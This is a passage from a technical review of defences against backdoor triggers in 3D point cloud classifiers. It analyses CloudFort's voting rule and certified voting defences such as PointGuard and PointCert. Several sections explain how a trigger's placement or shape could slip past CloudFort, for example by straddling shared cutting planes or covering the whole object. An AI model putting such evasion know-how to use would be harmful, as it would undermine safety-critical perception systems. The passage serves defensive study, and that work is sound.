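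The same threshold can make CloudFort miss a trigger. If the four sub-clouds without the ball are hard to recognise, the classifier might label them "person", "lamp", "plant" and "curtain". With "car", that makes five labels, so CloudFort declares no trigger and returns the label of the whole cloud, "car".

CloudFort also doesn't check whether the whole cloud's label matches the majority label of its sub-clouds. Lan and colleagues expect cutting to help partly by disrupting the trigger, so that it no longer matches what the model learned. But if every cut disrupted the trigger, all 32 sub-clouds would be correctly labelled "person", γ would be 0, and CloudFort would return the whole cloud's label, "car". If the trigger survived in only four sub-clouds, one in each partition, CloudFort would again return "car", because that label would have a count of four. A defender could catch both cases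 by comparing the whole cloud's label with the majority label.

Image defences handle an untrustworthy minority more carefully. McCoyd and colleagues' defence looks for clusters of neighbouring positions that agree on a label. If clusters support different labels, the defence treats the image as an attack and declines to classify it. Declining avoids misclassifying a clean image that merely looks suspicious, but a robot may not be able to wait for someone to check the image.

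*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) always returns a label, but it checks minority labels first. When hiding one region produces a minority label, it keeps that region hidden and hides a second one, trying every position. If the first region covered the patch, the rest of the image is clean and the label should stay the same each time. If it didn't, the label will probably change when the second region covers the patch. PatchCleanser returns the minority label only if that label never changes, and otherwise returns the majority label. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, it classified 83.9% of clean images correctly. For 62.1% of images, its label is provably correct even if a square patch covers 2% of the pixels.

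CloudFort could use a similar check. After the octant containing the ball is deleted, the person should still look like a person when a second region is removed. The desk that resembles a table without one octant might look like a desk again when a second is also removed, and CloudFort would then reject "table" and return "desk". Testing each of four minority predictions against the other 31 regions would take up to 124 more predictions. The check would also make it easier to miss a trigger, because a person missing two regions is harder to recognise, and a single changed label would make CloudFort return "car" again.

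### Do the partitions fail independently?

Lan and colleagues justify using several partitions with a probability argument. Let p be the chance that one partition removes an essential feature or creates a misleading shape. They argue that the chance of all k partitions failing together is

pᵏ

With p = 0.2 and four partitions, this is 0.0016, or about one object in 600.

But a false alarm does not require all four partitions to fail. Three are enough if they produce few different labels. Even if the failures were independent, the chance of at least three would be

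4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.027

or about one object in 37. If the partitions always failed together, the chance would be 0.2, the same as for a single partition. The true figure should lie somewhere between the two. Using four partitions therefore probably does reduce false alarms, but by much less than pᵏ suggests.

Independence is also a doubtful assumption. All four partitions use the same classifier on the same object, so a desk that looks like a table under one set of cuts is likely to look like one under another. The same problem arises in software that runs several versions of a program and takes a majority vote. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately developed versions fail independently. Ganssle, who edits *The Embedded Muse*, describes how 27 programmers each wrote a version from the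 same requirements, and each version was tested a million times. Many versions failed on the same inputs, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot justify the assumption for software that has to be extremely reliable. CloudFort's partitions have more in common than those separately developed programs did, because they all use one classifier.

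The four partitions share some of their planes. Rotating the three perpendicular planes about the x-axis leaves the plane x = 0 in place, and the rotations about the y- and z-axes likewise leave y = 0 and z = 0 in place. The partitions therefore use only nine different planes, three of which each belong to two partitions.

This matters when a plane cuts through the trigger. Suppose the ball's centre lies on x = 0. Both the original partition and the one turned about the x-axis divide the ball between two octants, so deleting either octant leaves half of it. Half a ball can be enough to trigger the backdoor, since Xiang and colleagues found that half spheres of about 16 points worked nearly as well as full ones. All eight sub-clouds in each of these partitions could then be labelled "car". In that case only the other two partitions can contain a disagreement, so γ can't exceed 2 and CloudFort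 returns the attacker's label.

A simple calculation shows how often this could happen. If a ball of radius 0.04 is placed in a random direction, 0.8 from the origin, the original planes would cut it about 15% of the time. At least two of the four partitions would cut it about 16% of the time. Under the pessimistic assumption that any piece of the ball still triggers the backdoor, two such cuts are enough to prevent CloudFort from declaring a trigger. The extra partitions therefore give no protection against this kind of failure, although the formula pᵏ would put the risk at 0.04%.

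Turning the planes about a slanted axis would avoid the shared planes, but even independent cuts would lower the figure only to about 10%. Overlapping regions would work better. McCoyd and colleagues made their square two pixels wider than the patch and moved it one pixel at a time, so that some positions always hide the whole patch. A version of CloudFort with overlapping regions could guarantee the same for any ball up to a chosen size, but it would need more predictions.

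## CloudFort's test results and the conditions it depends on

Lan and colleagues tested CloudFort on ModelNet40 against the ball attack of Xiang and colleagues. They picked eight random pairs of source and target classes and trained a PointNet, a PointNet++ and a DGCNN on poisoned data for each pair. The trigger was always the random sphere of 32 points, placed using Xiang and colleagues' search. The results below come from the 2024 preprint, and a journal version followed in 2025.

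### Seven pairs out of eight

Each cell gives the attack success rate with CloudFort in place, followed by source inference accuracy, both in per cent.

| Source and target | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop to chair | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 5 / 95 |
| Cone to lamp | 5 / 80 | 5 / 85 | 1 / 80 |
| Chair to toilet | 14 / 79 | 1 / 93 | 5 / 75 |
| Keyboard to stairs | 0 / 95 | 0 / 100 | 5 / 95 |
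| Bed to glass box | 9 / 82 | 4 / 93 | 9 / 84 |
| Bottle to car | 0 / 95 | 0 / 97 | 3 / 95 |
| Person to car | 10 / 75 | 5 / 85 | 0 / 80 |
| Car to plant | 94 / 2 | 76 / 24 | 63 / 12 |

With CloudFort, the attack succeeded at most 14% of the time on any of the three classifiers for seven of the pairs of source and target classes. Over those 21 tests, the average attack success rate was 3.9% and the average source inference accuracy was 88.7%. CloudFort mostly failed to stop the attack that makes classifiers label cars as plants.

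Lan and colleagues' table covers only defended models, and they show the undefended results in charts. Xiang and colleagues had attacked three of the same pairs (laptop to chair, cone to lamp, and chair to toilet) with the same kind of trigger. Without a defence, those attacks succeeded 87% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 14% in the table above.

A drop of that size is convincing, but the individual figures are less precise than they look. Nearly all the results for laptops, cones, keyboards and people are multiples of 5%, which suggests that each of these classes had only 20 test objects. If none of 20 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. The 1% for cones on DGCNN doesn't fit a test set of 20 objects and may be a misprint.

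CloudFort can also remove the attacker's label without restoring the correct one. On PointNet, 10% of the people with a ball were still classified as cars, 75% were classified as people, and 15% received some other label. Deleting an octant probably causes part of this loss in accuracy. In tests by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, PointNet kept about 91% of its usual accuracy when a chunk of the object was missing. With CloudFort, its average source inference accuracy was 87%, excluding the car-to-plant pair.

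### The cost in clean accuracy

Lan and colleagues report clean accuracy between 78.9% and 84.8% with CloudFort, while the unpoisoned models in the attack paper reached 88.5% to 91.5%. These figures make it hard to accept their conclusion that CloudFort improves security "without compromising their accuracy on benign samples".

Xiang and colleagues also report results for models that carry the same kind of backdoor, which are a closer baseline. The table gives average clean accuracy in per cent. The CloudFort columns leave out the car-to-plant pair, which Lan and colleagues did not run with one partition.

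| Model | Unpoisoned, no defence | Poisoned, no defence | CloudFort, one partition | CloudFort, four partitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 88.5 | 88.7 | 77.4 | 81.2 |
| PointNet++ | 91.5 | 91.0 | 81.9 | 84.4 |
| DGCNN | 91.4 | 91.1 | 76.7 | 79.9 |

By this comparison, CloudFort lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points on PointNet++, 7.5 on PointNet and 11 on DGCNN. DGCNN's error rate more than doubles, from about 9% to 20%.

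The undefended and defended accuracy figures come from separate papers that each trained their own models, so the size of the loss is uncertain. If Lan and colleagues' undefended models were less accurate than Xiang and colleagues', the true loss is smaller. There is almost certainly some loss, though, because CloudFort's false alarms nearly always replace a correct label with a wrong one.

On PointNet, CloudFort raises accuracy on triggered objects from at most about 4% to 87% for the seven pairs where it works, but lowers accuracy on clean objects by about 7.5 points. Overall accuracy therefore improves only if more than about 8% of the objects carry a trigger, and a real attacker would probably use the trigger far less often than that. A defender might still accept the loss in clean accuracy, because mistaking a pedestrian for a car at a moment the attacker has chosen can do much more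 harm than confusing a desk with a table.

### One partition instead of four

Lan and colleagues also tested a simpler version of CloudFort that uses only the original three planes and therefore eight sub-clouds. Its rule checks for the same ideal patterns as the full version's.

This version stopped the attacks about as well as the full version. Its average attack success rate over the seven pairs was 4.2%, compared with 3.9% for the full version, and its source inference accuracy was slightly higher, at 89.5%. The full version had a lower attack success rate on DGCNN (4.0% compared with 7.7%) but a higher one on PointNet (5.4% compared with 2.7%). Clean accuracy was the only measure that the full version improved on all three classifiers, by 2.5 to 3.8 points. Its 24 extra classifications per object therefore gave no clear gain in security.

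These results also bear on the argument that several partitions are unlikely to fail together. The one-partition version lost 11.3 points on PointNet compared with the attack paper's poisoned models. If 11.3% were the chance that one partition fails, Lan and colleagues' formula pᵏ would predict a loss of about 0.02 points with four partitions, but the actual loss was 7.5 points. Either the partitions tend to fail on the same objects, or the four-partition rule, which counts any disagreement, is easier to trigger by accident. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed the rule and the number of partitions together.

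Lan and colleagues don't say how they chose the thresholds in the full rule. If they adjusted them on the same eight attacks, the results would overstate how well the defence works against a new attack. It is somewhat reassuring that the simpler version also works, since it doesn't seem to depend on those thresholds.

### Why did cars become plants?

Lan and colleagues suggest that CloudFort failed on the car-to-plant attack because the poisoned model represents cars and plants in similar ways. This would make it hard for the defence to distinguish the trigger's effect from a genuine resemblance between the classes.

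To check this, they attacked PointNet with two more pairs that had cars as the source class. With "flower pot" as the target, the attack succeeded 6% of the time and source inference accuracy was 92%. With "bathtub", the figures were 18% and 74%. They then plotted PointNet's features for test objects from each class using UMAP, which reduces long lists of features to points on a flat map. One car landed among the plants, but none landed among the flower pots or bathtubs.

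I would not put much weight on one car in a plot, and neither should a defender.

The attack on PointNet succeeded with 94% of the cars, so a single outlier can't explain it. If cars in general resembled plants, the model should also mistake ordinary cars for plants, but Lan and colleagues don't report how often it does. The flower pot result also fits their explanation poorly, since a flower pot seems about as similar to a car as a potted plant is.

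The extra pairs show that the source class alone isn't the problem, because source inference accuracy could not have reached 92% unless PointNet recognised most cars with an octant missing. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity. The attacker's search depends on the target class, so the ball was probably in a different place for plants, flower pots and bathtubs.

The location could explain the failure just as well. Suppose the ball sat directly above the middle of the car's roof, on the vertical axis through the origin. At least one cutting plane in each of the four partitions contains that axis, so no single octant would hold the whole ball. If the part of the ball left in each sub-cloud still worked as a trigger, the classifier would label all 32 sub-clouds "plant". Xiang and colleagues use one location per pair for all three architectures. If Lan and colleagues did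 the same, a badly placed ball would also explain why all three classifiers failed on the same pair.

The CloudFort paper doesn't report where the ball was or how the classifiers labelled the sub-clouds. Either detail would help to show why the defence failed. If the cause is the similarity between cars and plants, cars should be labelled as plants even without the ball. Moving the ball should make the defence work if the cause is its location.

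### What has to be true of the trigger and the object

CloudFort declares a trigger only if at least three of the four partitions contain a disagreement. It can therefore recover the true class reliably only if, in at least three partitions, deleting a single octant stops the trigger from working. The classifier also has to recognise the object without the deleted octant.

The second condition leaves some room for error. Suppose that each partition has exactly one sub-cloud without the trigger, and that the other 28 sub-clouds all receive the attacker's label. CloudFort then returns the right answer if the classifier recognises the object in three of the four trigger-free sub-clouds. Two are enough if the other two receive different wrong labels, but the result is a tie if they receive the same wrong label, and one is never enough. If only three partitions remove the trigger, the classifier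 has to recognise the object in two of the three trigger-free sub-clouds.

Lan and colleagues tested only one kind of trigger. What follows for other kinds is inference from these conditions, not experimental evidence.

#### Balls on a cutting plane

The ball trigger from *PointBA* is a common benchmark, and CloudFort's turned planes may handle it poorly. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* reproduces this trigger as a ball of radius 0.05 centred at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If the cloud is centred on the origin, that point is far from the original planes. But because its coordinates are equal, it lies on the planes x = y, x = z and y = z. Each of the three turned partitions includes one of these planes, which would split the ball, so only the original partition could remove all of it.

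Half of the ball is probably enough to activate the backdoor, because a similar ball in *STONE* still worked after losing most of its points. If so, CloudFort would find a disagreement in only one partition and return the attacker's label. The one-partition version might well catch the same trigger, in which case the extra partitions would make the defence weaker.

#### Triggers in several places

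If either part of a two-part trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, deleting an octant helps only if it contains both parts. This could apply to the pairs of balls in *STONE*, which are placed one above the other. The original partition and the one turned about the vertical axis both divide the cloud at the horizontal plane through the origin. If the balls are on opposite sides of that plane, deleting an octant from either partition can't remove both. At most two partitions would then have a disagreement, and CloudFort needs three.

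If the model had instead learned to respond only to both balls together, deleting either one would disable the trigger, and more sub-clouds would receive the correct label. *STONE* doesn't report how its models respond to a single ball from a pair.

The main version of SPBA, Feng and colleagues' attack, alters 16 patches of the surface, which are unlikely to all fall in the same octant. Its single-patch version moves only 32 neighbouring points. CloudFort might stop the single-patch version, even though this attack stretches the surface and adds no points, because the location of the change matters more here than its type.

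#### Triggers that cover the whole object

A chair turned by 10° is still turned by 10° after any octant is deleted. The classifier would probably give most of its sub-clouds the attacker's label. Because these labels would agree, CloudFort would return the same label for the whole cloud. The same reasoning applies to IRBA's bending and to reconstruction errors.

Some of these triggers still work when much of the signal is missing. The intensity trigger of Ning and colleagues usually worked on PointNet even when it covered only 100 points, so losing an eighth of a larger trigger should make little difference. UAtt3D, the attack in *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* that spaces points evenly, succeeded 97.7% to 99.8% of the time against DGCNN on four defective versions of ModelNet40. It succeeded 91.3% of the time on real scans.

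CloudFort could still occasionally disrupt such an attack if removing part of the object weakened the trigger. But a defender would have no reason to expect the seven-to-one pattern the rule relies on.

### Sparse scans seen from one side

Lan and colleagues tested CloudFort by deleting octants from complete objects. A laser scan already lacks the object's far side, so CloudFort would be deleting part of an incomplete object. If the visible points fill only four of the eight octants, deleting one of those four removes a quarter of the points on average, rather than an eighth.

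CloudFort also depends on the number of points per object. In Xiang and colleagues' KITTI experiments, which used well-scanned objects, the classifier received 128 points per object, an average of 16 per octant. Deleting octants could remove much of the scan of a distant pedestrian or cyclist, a risk that Parsons and Li also see in outlier filters.

Centring the cloud on its visible points could also cause a problem, because a cutting plane may then run along the visible surface. A ball close to that surface would be more likely to straddle the plane.

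The decision rule would also need changing for a classifier with few classes. CloudFort treats a wide variety of labels as a sign that the object is clean, but the two-class KITTI model can produce only "vehicle" and "human". Every clean object with disagreements in three partitions would count as triggered, because two labels are too few to mark it as clean. Such disagreements might be rare, since the KITTI classifiers were at least 99% accurate on whole objects. A natural next experiment would be to run CloudFort on those models to find out.

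### Computing cost

For each object, CloudFort adds 32 classifications to the one the system would perform anyway. Each point appears in seven of the eight sub-clouds in a partition, so the classifier processes 29 times as many points in total. A vehicle that classifies 20 objects ten times a second would go from 200 classifications a second to 6,600. Lan and colleagues call the method lightweight but give no running times. It certainly takes less computation than retraining a model, and a graphics processor can handle many sub-clouds at once, but the extra computation is repeated for every object.

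A defender could avoid nearly half of this computation on most clean objects without changing any answer. Once the eight sub-clouds in each of two partitions have matching labels, at most two partitions can contain a disagreement, so the verdict must be "no trigger". CloudFort could then stop after 16 sub-clouds and classify the whole cloud.

### Tests by other researchers

No other group seems to have published a test of CloudFort. Later attack papers have mostly tested against other defences, such as outlier removal, PointCRT and STRIP. Parsons and Li discuss CloudFort but do not test it.

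Parsons and Li also cite Lan and colleagues' observation that outlier filters do little against backdoor triggers. Lan and colleagues say this about PointCVaR, but they report no experiments with it or any other competing defence. PointCVaR's own tests suggest that it can work, at least against a small ball. Against *PointBA*'s dirty-label ball, its 20-step version came close to the source inference accuracy that CloudFort achieved on the seven successful pairs. The triggers differ, so a direct comparison would be useful.

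No one has reported an attack designed to defeat CloudFort. Xiang and colleagues' attack predates the defence by three years, and its search for a trigger location does not factor in cutting planes. CloudFort uses the same publicly known planes for every object. Choosing the planes at random for each object would make it harder for an attacker to rely on their position and would require no extra classifications, but it would not help against triggers that cover the whole object.

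## PointGuard and PointCert: voting with a proof

A simple majority vote fails with CloudFort's large sub-clouds because most of them still contain the trigger. If each sub-cloud holds only a few points, most contain no part of the trigger, and the majority vote should give the correct label. The defender can also calculate the maximum number of votes that a trigger of a given size could change. If the winning label's lead is too large for those changes to overturn, this proves that the trigger did not affect the answer.

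### PointGuard: random samples

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) was the first defence of this kind for point clouds, designed to protect against evasion attacks. It draws k points at random from the cloud and classifies them with an ordinary model, the base classifier. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label. The standard settings are k = 16 and 10,000 repetitions.

Suppose an attacker adds 32 points to a cloud of 2,048. The probability that a random sample of 16 points avoids all of them is

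q = C(2048, 16) / C(2080, 16) ≈ 0.78

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. The samples that avoid the trigger are ordinary samples of the original object, so the labels appear among them in their original proportions. Write p₁ for the original share of the leading label and p₂ for the share of the runner-up. In the worst case, every sample that contains a trigger point goes to the runner-up. The leading label still wins if

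q · p₁ > q · p₂ + (1 − q), or equivalently p₁ − p₂ > 1/q − 1

For 32 added points, the right-hand side is 0.28, so a lead of more than 28 percentage points is enough. The cloud's certified size is the largest number of points for which the condition holds.

The defender can't compute the two shares exactly, because a cloud of 2,048 points has more than 10³⁹ possible samples of 16. PointGuard estimates them from its 10,000 samples, using a cautious lower limit for p₁ and upper limit for p₂. An unlucky draw can still make these limits wrong, so the guarantee is probabilistic. In the main tests, Liu and colleagues set the chance of an error to one in 10,000 for each cloud. If the two limits overlap, PointGuard gives no answer.

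Certified accuracy is the share of test clouds that a defence classifies correctly with a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the answer. On ModelNet40, PointGuard had a certified accuracy of 69.7% against an attacker who could modify any 30 points, while an undefended PointNet misclassified every cloud under an actual attack of that size.

PointGuard's certified accuracy is only slightly lower than the measured accuracy of DUP-Net, a defence that has no proof. When an attack deleted 50, 100 and 150 points, DUP-Net's accuracy was 76.1%, 67.7% and 57.7%. PointGuard's certified accuracy was 73.4%, 64.3% and 53.5%, and those figures hold for every possible deletion of the same size.

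### PointCert: one point, one vote

In PointGuard, a single added point can turn up in many samples. Fixing the random seed would remove the uncertainty about the estimates, but in the worst case one added point could then affect every sample. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, avoid both problems by dividing the cloud into m sub-clouds that share no points. The method works as follows:

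1. Write each point's coordinates, and any extra values such as colour, as one string of text.
2. Feed the string to a hash function, which turns it into a large number. The same string always gives the same number, but the numbers look random.
3. Divide the number by m. The remainder decides which sub-cloud the point joins.
4. Classify every sub-cloud that contains at least one point, and return the label with the most votes. If labels tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed list of classes.

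With 10,000 points and m = 400, each sub-cloud holds about 25 points scattered over the whole object. Zhang and colleagues use MD5, a standard hash function that produces sub-clouds of similar size. A simpler hash based on the average of a point's coordinates made the sizes less even and lowered certified accuracy.

The hash depends only on the point itself, so the other points stay in their sub-clouds whatever the attacker adds. Using a point's position in the data file instead would not work, because inserting one point near the start would shift all the later ones.

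#### Deriving the certified size

Let M_y be the number of votes for the winning label y, and M_l the number for another label l. An added point joins one sub-cloud and can change only that sub-cloud's vote. After an attacker adds t points, y has therefore lost at most t votes and l has gained at most t. The label y is still ahead or level if

M_y − t ≥ M_l + t

which requires a lead of at least 2t. A tie is good enough if y comes before l in the list of classes. Otherwise y needs one more vote. The certified size is therefore

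t = ⌊ (M_y − max over l ≠ y of (M_l + b_l)) / 2 ⌋

where b_l is 1 if l comes before y in the list and 0 if it comes after, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Deleting a point also affects one vote, so the same formula applies. Moving a point can change two votes, because its new coordinates give it a new hash, which usually puts it in a different sub-cloud. The formula therefore divides by 4 instead of 2. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no larger certificate is possible without knowing more about the base classifier. For any cloud, they can construct a base classifier and an attack that changes the answer by perturbing one more point than the certificate covers.

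The ball in Xiang and colleagues' attack has 32 points, so the winning label needs a lead of at least 64 votes, or 65 if the runner-up comes earlier in the list. The invented examples below use m = 400 and assume that "person" comes before "car".

| Votes for person | Votes for car | Votes for other labels | Certified number of added points | Worst result after adding 32 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
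| 300 | 60 | 40 | 120 | person, 268 to 92 |
| 232 | 168 | 0 | 32 | person, after a 200–200 tie |
| 190 | 150 | 60 | 20 | car, 182 to 158 |

The attack might still fail in the last example, since a sub-cloud with one trigger point and 25 genuine ones may keep its correct label, but the defender has no proof that the attack will fail.

In practice the defender receives the cloud with the trigger already in it and never sees the original. The proof also works from the received cloud back to the original. If the received cloud has a certified size of at least 32, deleting any 32 of its points would not change the answer, even if those points were the trigger ball.

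### How PointCert performed

Zhang and colleagues tested PointCert on ModelNet40 with 10,000 points per cloud. With m = 400 and a PointNet trained on sub-clouds, PointCert's certified accuracy was 79% against an attacker who could add, delete or move up to 50 points in any combination. A certificate against 50 moved points requires a lead of at least 200 votes, which is also enough for 100 added points. The 79% therefore also applies to a trigger of 32 added points.

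PointGuard certified no clouds in this test, although it had done well in the paper that introduced it. Zhang and colleagues gave it samples of 256 points, the size at which its accuracy on unaltered clouds was similar to PointCert's. A random sample of 256 points out of 10,000 avoids 50 altered points only 27% of the time, so the attacker could control most of the votes. Smaller samples would have let PointGuard tolerate more altered points but made its certified accuracy without an attack much lower than PointCert's.

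Lowering m gives each sub-cloud more points, which raises accuracy on unaltered clouds. But each altered point then affects a larger share of the votes, so certified accuracy falls to zero with fewer altered points. In PointGuard, larger samples likewise raise accuracy but weaken protection.

PointCert took up to about half a second per cloud, even though its sub-clouds are small. At that speed it could classify only about two objects a second, far too few for a moving vehicle.

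#### Teaching the classifier to read 25 points

A classifier trained on whole objects does poorly on 25 scattered points. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of using PointCert:

- A customer applies it directly to a classifier trained in the usual way. This gave the lowest certified accuracy.
- The company that trains the classifier splits every training cloud into sub-clouds and trains on those. This gave the highest.
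- A customer with an ordinary classifier trains a completion network, which turns each sub-cloud into a fuller cloud before classification. This came in between.

The completion network is trained both to reproduce the original object and to produce clouds that the classifier labels correctly. Using both goals gave higher certified accuracy than reproduction alone. A customer who can see only the classifier's outputs can train a copy that imitates them, then use the copy to train the completion network. This requires point clouds, which CloudFort's defender doesn't have, so that defender could use only the direct method.

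#### Dense clouds make the proof easier

A unanimous vote among m sub-clouds certifies at most about m/2 added points. If the base classifier needs around 25 points per sub-cloud, m can't exceed 1/25 of the number of points in the cloud, so the certificate can't exceed 2% of that number, which is 200 added points for a cloud of 10,000 and 20 for one of 1,024. In Xiang and colleagues' KITTI test, the attacker added 32 points to objects of 256 points, for which the limit would be five.

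The 10,000-point test may also overstate PointCert's robustness when the trigger is a real object, because a scanner that records an object in more detail also records more points on the ball. The 32-point ball was designed for clouds of 2,048 points. At the density of a 10,000-point cloud, it would have about 156 points. Certifying against it would require a lead of 312 votes out of 400, but the clouds counted in the 79% figure are only guaranteed a lead of 200.

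Zhang and colleagues report that PointCert still outperformed earlier defences when every cloud had fewer points. But when attacks deleted thousands of points, PointGuard was more accurate than PointCert, because PointGuard's samples always have k points while PointCert's sub-clouds shrink. Occlusion in a real scan would probably have a similar effect.

### Why the proof also covers a backdoored classifier

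All of these tests used evasion attacks on base classifiers that had no backdoor. The theorem still covers a backdoored classifier, because the proof's only assumption about the classifier is that it always gives the same sub-cloud the same label.

Suppose a poisoned classifier returns "car" whenever a sub-cloud contains even one point of the ball. The ball's 32 points can fall in at most 32 of the 400 sub-clouds. At least 368 sub-clouds therefore contain the same points as they would without the ball, so the classifier gives them the same labels. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) argues more generally that a model certified against small changes to its input is also safe from backdoors whose triggers are changes of that kind.

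The same reasoning applies to a backdoor in the completion network, because the network and the classifier together act as one base classifier and the network processes only one sub-cloud at a time. A backdoored repair network that processes the whole cloud is not limited in this way.

However, the theorem guarantees only that the answer will not change, so a certified answer can still be wrong. A classifier that labels everything "car" would give all 400 votes to "car" for every pedestrian, and PointCert could certify that answer against about 200 added points. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so the owner of a suspect classifier would have to measure it on that classifier, using clean clouds with trustworthy labels. A published figure for a clean PointNet is weak evidence about a model from an unknown supplier.

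Training on sub-clouds might also make the backdoor harder to plant. If a trainer splits a poisoned pedestrian into 400 sub-clouds, all labelled "car", the ball's 32 points will typically land in about 31 of them. The other 369 contain only points from an ordinary pedestrian, with a false label. The classifier would have few examples linking the ball to cars, and 15 such pedestrians would probably reduce its general accuracy only slightly. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would take only a small change to Xiang and colleagues' experiments.

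#### Hash first, then centre and scale

A defender could lose the guarantee by centring the cloud before hashing its points. Adding 32 points at a distance of 0.8 from the centre of a 10,000-point cloud moves the average position by up to 0.0026, so subtracting the new average changes every point's coordinates slightly. The change would hardly matter to the classifier, but it would give each point a new hash and move nearly all of them to different sub-clouds.

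Scaling causes the same problem if the ball becomes the farthest object from the centre. The defender should therefore hash the raw coordinates first, then centre and scale each sub-cloud separately. Each added point then affects only its own sub-cloud, as the theorem requires.

### Dividing by hash or by position

Hashing scatters a ball's points across many sub-clouds, so each extra point can change another vote. Dividing the cloud by position keeps the ball's points together, so a dense ball affects no more parts than a sparse one of the same size. However, each part then contains only a piece of the object.

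In *Provable Defense Against Clustering Attacks on 3D Point Clouds*, Denipitiyage, Ajanthan and colleagues divide the point cloud by position, choose the label by vote, and provide a proof. They cut space into small cubes, repeatedly choose k of the cubes that contain points, and classify the points in those cubes together. CloudFort, by Lan and colleagues, also divides the cloud by position, but it infers the label from a pattern of disagreements and has no proof.

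The certificate depends on how many cubes the attacker's ball of points touches. Suppose a cloud with a ball fills 300 cubes and each sample uses 16 of them. If the ball lies inside one cube, it appears in 5.3% of the samples. The theorem requires a lead of twice that share, or about 11 percentage points. If the ball sits on a corner where eight cubes meet, part of it appears in 36% of the samples and the required lead rises to 72 points. A ball of radius 0.04 can't touch more than eight cubes with sides of 0.1, however many points it has.

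Denipitiyage and colleagues tested the method on ModelNet40 by adding small objects to the clouds to fool PointNet. With cubes of side 0.1, the method's accuracy was about the same as PointGuard's when the object had fewer than 75 points. With more points, the method's accuracy stayed high while PointGuard's fell. They report accuracy only under specific attacks, not certified accuracy, so the test doesn't show how many clouds have a lead large enough for the proof. For practical reasons, they classify a random selection of the possible samples, not all of them, so the vote is an estimate, as in PointGuard.

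### Triggers that change every point

A rotation trigger moves nearly every point of an object, but with m = 400 PointCert can certify at most 100 moved points, and the clouds in its tests have 10,000. The rotation also survives in every sub-cloud, as it does with CloudFort, so all 400 votes could go to the target class. IRBA's bending, other deformations of the whole object, and rescaling raise the same problem when used as triggers.

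Triggers that change only some points fall in between. Feng and colleagues' single-patch attack moves 32 points, so the defence would need a lead of 128 votes. Ning and colleagues' intensity trigger counts as moving points if the hash includes intensity, since a new value gives a new hash. If the defender hashed only the coordinates, each affected point would stay in its sub-cloud and could change just one vote. With 400 sub-clouds, that would raise the limit from 100 altered intensities to 200. The trigger usually covers a large share of the cloud, so this would help only against its smallest versions.

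#### A separate proof for rotations

Pérez, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *3DeformRS*, certify rotations and several other deformations by applying many random versions of the same deformation to the input. For a rotation, they turn the object by random angles between −λ and λ, classify each copy, and take a vote. If the leading label has share p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the answer stays the same for any further turn of up to

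λ · (p₁ − p₂)

With λ = 30° and shares of 80% and 10%, the certificate covers rotations of up to 21°. The estimate comes from 1,000 random copies and has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

This proof also assumes nothing about the classifier, so it could cover a backdoor triggered by a 10° rotation. Whether the correct label's lead is large enough depends on which angles activate the backdoor. Suppose the model gives the target label to objects turned 5° to 30° in one direction, and the correct label at all other angles. The correct label's share is then 58% and the target label's is 42%, so the certificate covers rotations of only up to 5°.

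On ModelNet40, the average certified rotation about the z-axis was about 151° for a PointNet trained with such rotations and 74° for a DGCNN trained without them. It was 17° for a PointNet on real scans. All of these models were clean. The defender also has to choose the deformation in advance, and IRBA's uneven bending was not tested.

#### FreqCert: small movements of many points

*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) presents FreqCert, a method meant to certify predictions against small movements of all the points at once. FreqCert computes smooth and jagged patterns across the whole cloud, much as SPBA does within a patch, and sorts the points into 32 overlapping groups according to which pattern is strongest at each point. It then draws 128 points from each group, classifies each sample, and takes a vote. The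 idea is that a slight movement should change the groups of only a few points.

On ModelNet40, FreqCert reported certified accuracy above zero for total movements of up to 0.12, where total movement is the square root of the sum of the squared distances that the points move. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the points and takes a vote, certified nothing beyond 0.02. If all 1,024 points move equally, a total of 0.12 allows each to move by less than 0.004. A 10° rotation moves a point that is 0.4 from the axis by 0.07, almost 19 times as far.

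The proof also has serious gaps. It is meant to show that the points stay in the same groups, but a classifier's output can change when the points in a group move, even if the group keeps the same members. A backdoored classifier may have learned to respond to that kind of movement. One step assumes that 2x + x² is less than x/2 for small positive x, which is false for every positive x. FreqCert's certified figures therefore shouldn't count as guarantees. The method still kept more than 70% accuracy against an evasion attack with a total movement of 1.0, which is evidence that the vote helps in practice.

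*EPiC* (Levi and Gilboa, 2023) combines predictions from local patches, winding paths across the surface and random samples. This improves accuracy on damaged clouds but provides no certificate. Levi and Gilboa also tested PointGuard with 1,000 samples on rotated and rescaled objects, and its error was nearly twice that of a single DGCNN. Voting over small samples can therefore make a classifier more sensitive to changes that affect the whole object.

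### Splitting the training set instead

A trainer can apply the same voting idea to the training data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use a hash to split the training set into separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote on every input. Each training sample goes to one part, so adding a poisoned sample can change only one model.

The certificate has the same form as PointCert's, with models in place of sub-clouds. Adding or deleting training samples cannot change the answer if the number of samples is at most half the winning label's lead, rounded down after allowing for the tie rule. Xiang and colleagues' attack adds 15 poisoned samples, which can change at most 15 votes, so a lead of 30 is enough, or 31 if the runner-up wins ties. Altering an existing sample counts as deleting one and adding another, so 15 altered samples would require a lead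 of 60.

The proof requires each model's training to depend only on the samples in its own part. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the samples before training and fix the random seeds. Otherwise, adding one sample could change the order of other models' training data, which could change their votes.

#### What the certificate means for a triggered input

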